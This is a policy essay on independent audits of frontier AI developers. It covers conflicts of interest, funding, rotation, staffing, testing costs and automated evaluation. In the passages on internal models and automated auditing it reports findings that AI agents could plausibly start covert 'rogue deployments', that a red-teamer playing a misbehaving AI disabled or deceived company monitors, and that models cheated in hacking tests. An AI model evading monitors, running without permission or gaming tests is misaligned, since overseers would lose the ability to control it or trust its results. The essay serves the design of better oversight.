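The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, by Ziosi and her co-authors, shows how often people in this small field change employers. By the time it appeared in November 2026, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential summaries under SB 53. Two more had moved to Coefficient Giving, which funds AVERI. Dean Ball, an outside adviser on the report, had joined OpenAI. Ball had also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, as had Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who co-wrote the Carnegie report.

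The report itself disclosed all of these moves, and none of them shows that anyone changed a sentence to please a future employer. Such moves also have benefits, since a state official who has studied frontier AI policy will be better at spotting a vague summary, and a former evaluator may improve a developer's tests from inside.

An organisation's funding rules don't cover the conflict of interest that individuals face when they hope to work for a developer. Suppose an evaluator earns $250,000 and hopes for a job at a developer that pays $500,000. If a harsh report reduced the chance of getting that job by 20 percentage points, it would cost the evaluator an average of $50,000 a year, even if the evaluator's employer took no money from the developer. Evaluators who used to work at a developer may also be asked to judge tests that their friends designed. The rapid departure of CAISI's director,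 a former Anthropic researcher, shows that past employment at a developer can cause political trouble as well.

### Taking the choice away from developers

Brundage and colleagues hoped for progress by the end of 2026 on new ways to pay auditors. Instead, six companies have promised to hire their own auditors by then.

If a regulator assigned the auditors, a developer could not look for a lenient one. The Gujarat trial supports assignment, but only in combination with other changes. The main objection is that the regulator may choose badly. A random draw could send a biology specialist to judge hacking tests, and a political appointee could send a friendly auditor to a favoured company. Developers would also object to opening their files to someone they had not chosen, especially if that person had recently worked for a competitor.

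Drawing the certifier at random from a short list of assessors qualified in the subject would remove much of the developer's influence over the choice. The developer could reject one name for a stated reason, such as a recent job at a rival. If only two organisations were qualified, rejecting one would amount to choosing the other, so the regulator would have to rule on each objection.

A levy on developers could pay for the audits. Five audits at $3 million each would cost $15 million a year, and back-checks might add $3 million. Split equally among five developers, the total would be $3.6 million each. That is about 0.7% of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, and much less for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could greatly expand the supply of assessors.

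A levy needs a law, or an agreement that every developer will join, and someone to run the fund. An industry association would answer to its members, who could favour cheap audits. A government body might do better, but its budget could still be cut. The SEC was able to cut the PCAOB's budget even though the PCAOB is funded by levies, mainly on listed companies. Fixing the levy in law for several years would make such cuts harder.

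### Insurers, customers and investors

An insurer that covers a developer against AI accidents loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI often talks to insurers, who might require audits before covering AI companies or their business customers.

However, an insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it would have to cover. If a cyberattack has a 0.1% yearly chance of happening and would cause $50 billion in damage, the average yearly harm to society is $50 million. But if the insurer's policy pays out at most $500 million, its average yearly loss is only $500,000. It would not pay $3 million for an audit, even one certain to prevent the attack. Insurers might also exclude AI from their policies, and then they would have no reason to pay for audits. An insurer that badly wanted a developer's business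 might accept an easy audit to win it.

Business customers could demand an audit before buying a model, and investors could demand one before investing. Credit ratings provide some evidence that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

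Customers would have trouble hiring a certifier together. Each would prefer that another customer paid, and the developer would still control access to the model. They would mostly care whether the model worked reliably for them, not whether it could help a stranger attack a hospital. Investors have a further conflict. They may want to know the truth before they invest, but may not want it published afterwards, because a bad report could reduce the value of their shares.

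### Rotation, cooling-off and liability

Rotation limits how much future income a client can offer an auditor. It also brings in someone who might notice what the previous auditor missed. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation achieves little on its own, since an auditor can still win other clients by being known as lenient. For AI, a new assessor would also have to spend months learning how a developer builds and tests its models. With only a few qualified assessors, two might exchange clients every three years, and each would have reason to avoid criticizing the other's work.

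A better compromise would be a single fixed term of three or four years that the developer can neither renew nor end early. The auditor would have time to learn the company, and its reports, whether favourable or harsh, wouldn't affect how long it stayed. The back-checker should be a different organisation, so that an outsider examines the auditor's work before a successor does.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, but warn that a long wait may be unworkable when so few people have the skills. They would let recent employees of a developer work on a narrow technical part of its audit, but not lead the audit. A one-year wait seems most important for people who have just led a developer's audit and want to join that developer, since they decide the report's conclusions. The wait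 might discourage some good candidates from joining an auditor, unless the auditor paid them during it.

Disclosure is less burdensome, and it would at least let readers see recent job changes. Johnson reports that California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one creating a registry of AI evaluators and the other setting standards for independent verification organisations. Johnson names conflicts of interest among the problems the state faces. The registry would be a good place to list each evaluator's funders and its senior staff's recent employers, if the state collected that information.

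Liability raises the cost of leniency, but only up to what the auditor can pay. A non-profit with $10 million in assets can't pay an $80 million judgement. With a 5% chance of discovery, its expected loss is at most $500,000, so the heavier penalty in the earlier example would barely affect it. Insurance could cover the rest, but then the insurer would pay for most of the auditor's mistake. Large accounting firms have more to lose, but that did not deter Andersen, which lost its whole auditing business.

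Heavy liability could also drive honest assessors out, which may be why the FRONTIER Act would give licensed ones so much protection. Without an agreed standard for elicitation, courts would struggle to tell a careless audit from a careful one that missed something. It would be fairer to punish acts that are easier to prove, such as signing for a test that nobody examined or hiding a payment. Making the lead auditor sign personally would help. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that such signatures have improved financial audits.

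### An internal audit team that reports to the board

Many companies have internal auditors who are separate from the product teams and report to a committee of the board. At a frontier developer, they could watch tests all year, not just during an outside auditor's visits. They could record every run as it happened, including any the company might prefer not to publish, and tell the board directly if a product manager shortened a test to meet a release date. An outside auditor can't do most of this afterwards if nobody kept the logs.

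Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. The company pays its internal auditors, often partly in shares that would lose value if a release were late. The directors they report to also have a duty to the company and may want the release as much as its managers do. Many of Boeing's representatives felt pressure from their managers even though they had a formal duty to the FAA.

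A board could reduce that pressure by having its own committee, not the chief executive, decide the internal auditors' pay, promotion and dismissal, and by paying them in cash instead of shares. The outside auditor should then meet the internal auditors without managers present and ask for every finding they sent to the board, including those the directors decided not to act on.

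## Staff, time and cost

Changing who chooses and pays the certifier would not by itself produce more people able to do the work. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) reported in November that there are too few auditors to staff a demanding audit regime. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills involved, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one".

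### Who is available

The UK's AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million for the year. METR had 35 staff in August, up from about 25 in an older job advert, *Senior Software Engineer*. In January, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to employ 14 people for two years, Kahn reported, but it doesn't carry out audits.

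These head counts include managers and support staff. Apollo Research, SecureBio, the EU AI Office and the commercial firms would add to the total.

The British institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. That is about one a month over the 29 months from its creation to the end of March 2026.

Staff at the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). METR advertised base pay of $250,000 to $450,000 for researchers this spring, and by August it was offering up to $503,000. METR's *Careers* page calls its base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs, but base pay leaves out shares. The Star reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. A stake worth $50,000 at the first valuation would be worth about $11 million at the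 second, before allowing for any new shares the company had issued. No non-profit or government can offer that, but many of the British institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of talent. The Chinese financial site 金融界 carried the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR has still grown. It reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June that strong interest from candidates had let it hire excellent researchers, some from top PhD programmes.

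### What every release would take

OpenAI has issued at least six major models or updates in 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. Anthropic has issued at least five: Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview (which it withheld from the general public), Fable 5 with Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If the five largest developers each average five major releases a year, assessors would face 25 a year.

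A light check would give a second opinion on the model. It would take 100 person-days per release if two testers each spent ten working days on each of four subjects (hacking, biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, and deception), and coordination and writing took another 20 person-days. Ten working days is in line with the one to two weeks that the AI Security Institute allows for an automated round.

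A deep examination would support a certificate for the developer's own tests. Suppose five testers each spend 40 working days on each of four subjects, repeating some of the developer's tests and trying better ways to elicit the model's capabilities. Colleagues spend another 200 person-days reading logs, interviewing staff and writing the report. The total is 1,000 person-days.

If an assessor can spend 150 days a year on assessments and needs the rest for building tests, training and leave, light checks of all 25 releases would require 17 people, and deep examinations would require 167. The British institute and METR have about 135 staff between them. Even if half of them worked only on assessments, they could cover all 25 releases only with light checks.

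The size of the deep team is the least certain assumption. Halving that size would cut the requirement to 83 people, which is still more than the two organisations could spare.

Money is a smaller obstacle. AVERI's budget is about $460,000 per person per year. If a person costs $450,000 a year and works 150 days, each person-day costs $3,000. A light check would then cost $300,000 and a deep one $3 million, excluding any unusually large computing costs. The $300,000 figure matches the estimate by Brundage and colleagues for the cheapest audit at their lowest assurance level. Deep checks of all 25 releases would cost $75 million, or $15 million per developer.

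Time is a tighter constraint than money. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5 before its release, a quarter of the time assumed in this estimate. The British institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, which was soon enough to be useful but far too soon to allow an examination of Anthropic's records. Developers also don't schedule their releases around assessors' availability. If 25 deep examinations started at random times, about four would be under way on an average day, but about a fifth of the time there would be at least six, which would require at least 150 people.

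### Why the same check costs more each year

METR's original measure of how long a task AI can complete relied mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less. METR released a longer set in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described that set as "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost everything in it. In the same month, METR's Joel Becker said staff were "increasingly nervous" about the measurements they published, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

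In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. The article reports that, in the original plot, the length of task that frontier models can complete doubled every four months.

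At that rate, a test needs tasks eight times as long after a year. Suppose an assessor wants 30 tasks and, to compare the model with people, pays three experts $100 an hour to attempt each one. If the tasks take eight hours, the experts' fees are $72,000. A year later, the tasks take 64 hours and the fees are $576,000. The year after that, the tasks take 512 hours, the fees are $4.6 million, and each attempt takes an expert about 13 weeks. The developer might replace the model before the experts finished. Assessors can estimate how long a task takes instead of timing people on it, but then the comparison is based on a guess.

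Running the model also costs more. In July the British institute warned that cheap tests may understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

METR ran into a different problem when measuring how much AI speeds up software developers by randomly allowing or forbidding its use. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. Others now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measures how much AI helped. METR considers the method unreliable in its present form. An uplift study on biological weapons could have the same problem if its volunteers no longer know how to work without AI.

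### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate describes one version of a model in one setting. The AI Security Institute lists changes after release that might warrant a new test, including adding web search, lengthening the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and letting customers fine-tune the model. Outsiders can also invent better harnesses, which improve a model's abilities even if the developer changes nothing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading "within days or weeks".

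If there is a 10% chance each week of a change that would invalidate the result, the result of an eight-week examination has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of still being valid when the assessor signs.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For a hacking test, the certificate could list the model version, the tools, the token budget and the best public harness at the time. It would lapse if the developer changed the model, tools or token budget, or if anyone showed that a newer harness produced much better results. This is more useful than a fixed expiry date, but someone has to watch for these changes. The developer would be the first to know about its own changes and would have a reason to call them minor.

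### Models that never reach the public

A check at release misses any model that the company keeps for itself, such as the research model in the Hugging Face breach.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November drew on benchmark scores for internal models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support the view that progress had not sped up much, apart from one jump at Mythos. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that developers hold unreleased models stronger than the public ones and run their AI with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders, though this figure is loose. A certifier who tests only what customers receive,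 with a customer's budget, will learn little about what the company itself can do.

METR has shown that outsiders can examine internal models. In early 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report. It examined the possibility of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

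Based on this experience, METR argues that periodic reviews of a whole company are more promising than reviews of one model at its public release. Its argument concerns misalignment, where the danger can begin as soon as staff start using a model. The argument is weaker for misuse, because outsiders can't use a model to plan an attack until the company gives them access or someone steals it. For biological weapons, the public release is therefore still a sensible time to check.

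### Letting AI do the auditing

Automation could save the most labour, since AI systems already run tests, grade answers and read transcripts. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

Suppose a hacking test produces 10,000 transcripts and the model cheated in 200 of them. An AI monitor catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts. Reviewers then read 670 transcripts instead of 10,000 and miss 20 cases of cheating. They can estimate how many they missed by also reading a random sample of the transcripts the monitor did not flag.

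Automated auditors are much weaker at deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AuditBench's AI investigator often missed hidden behaviours, even with its best tool. AI systems are improving quickly, so these results may soon be out of date, but for now a certifier could not leave test design or the final judgement to an automated auditor.

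Monitors can also be fooled. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or deceived the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately with access to the researcher's notes, similar to the access they often have to a model's reasoning.

If running and grading tests took 400 of the 1,000 person-days in a deep examination, and automation removed 90% of that work, 640 days would remain. Deep examination of every release would then need 107 people instead of 167. Assessors would also have to decide whose AI to use, because most of the strongest models belong to the companies they examine. A developer's model might grade its maker's tests too generously, so an assessor should compare grades from at least two companies' models and check them against human graders.

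### Sharing tests and examining fewer releases

Six assessors who shared the $576,000 set of long tasks would pay $96,000 each and could compare results directly. But if every assessor used the same tasks, they would all miss the same abilities, and one leak would spoil the test for everyone. They could share the software and the human baselines while each kept some private tasks.

Another way to save work is to examine only some releases in depth. Using the same assumptions as before, the options compare as follows:

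| Plan | Person-days a year | Assessors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light check of every release | 2,500 | 17 |
| Deep examination of five releases drawn at random, light check of the other 20 | 7,000 | 47 |
| Deep review of each company every four months, light check of every release | 17,500 | 117 |
| Deep examination of every release | 25,000 | 167 |

If the assessor picked five models at random each year for deep examination, a developer with five releases would have a 71% chance of having at least one examined. That would give developers a strong incentive to keep honest records. It would protect less against a particular dangerous model, which would have an 80% chance of getting only the light check. The assessor could reduce that risk by also examining in depth any model whose light check showed a large jump in capability.

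The third plan resembles part of the Mass Wins Act, a Massachusetts bill that was still before the state legislature in mid-November. Irwin reports that the bill would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Reviews of the whole company could also cover internal models, which makes them a better use of the same number of days than reviews of releases. Brundage and colleagues would combine deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automated monitoring of things that change daily.

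Practitioners disagree about sampling a model's everyday work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to observe a model in conditions it doesn't identify as a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both spoke to Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* They may have different purposes in mind, since samples of real use can show whether a model behaves as well in everyday work as it did in a test, but not what it would do for an attacker who hasn't yet appeared.

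### Accountants, hackers and biologists

Brundage told Kahn that the problem of finding enough auditors could be overcome. He imagines "dream teams" of people from an audit firm, a computer security testing company and an AI safety non-profit, perhaps with an academic. Existing accounting and testing firms could quickly supply the first two kinds of member.

Chiodo sets a stricter condition, saying that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. He also thinks auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none.

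The two views are compatible if each recruit does the work they are qualified for. Suppose accountants can do 300 of the 1,000 days in a deep examination, by tracing test runs through the logs and checking who approved what, and security testers can do another 200 on the hacking tests. AI and biology specialists would still have to do the other 500. Examining 25 releases would then take 83 specialists, about half the original number. An accounting firm that replaced these specialists with more accountants would be reporting on tests it couldn't judge.

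Optimistic practitioners mostly expect the supply of auditors to grow, while pessimistic ones describe current conditions. Nat Purser of AVERI called continuing audits "a really intensive ask" but did not think the challenge was insurmountable. Barnes said METR did not have the capacity to do all the work that was needed. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, said the speed of the technology compared with that of governments kept her up at night.

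Meanwhile, politicians are adding to the demand. Johnson reported that California's governor asked experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced developers, and on what should count as an adequate audit. In Congress, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a bill that would build up private verification organisations gradually and have the government do some of the work until they were ready. That would require a much larger government tester than CAISI, whose $10 million would pay for about 22 people at AVERI's cost per person.
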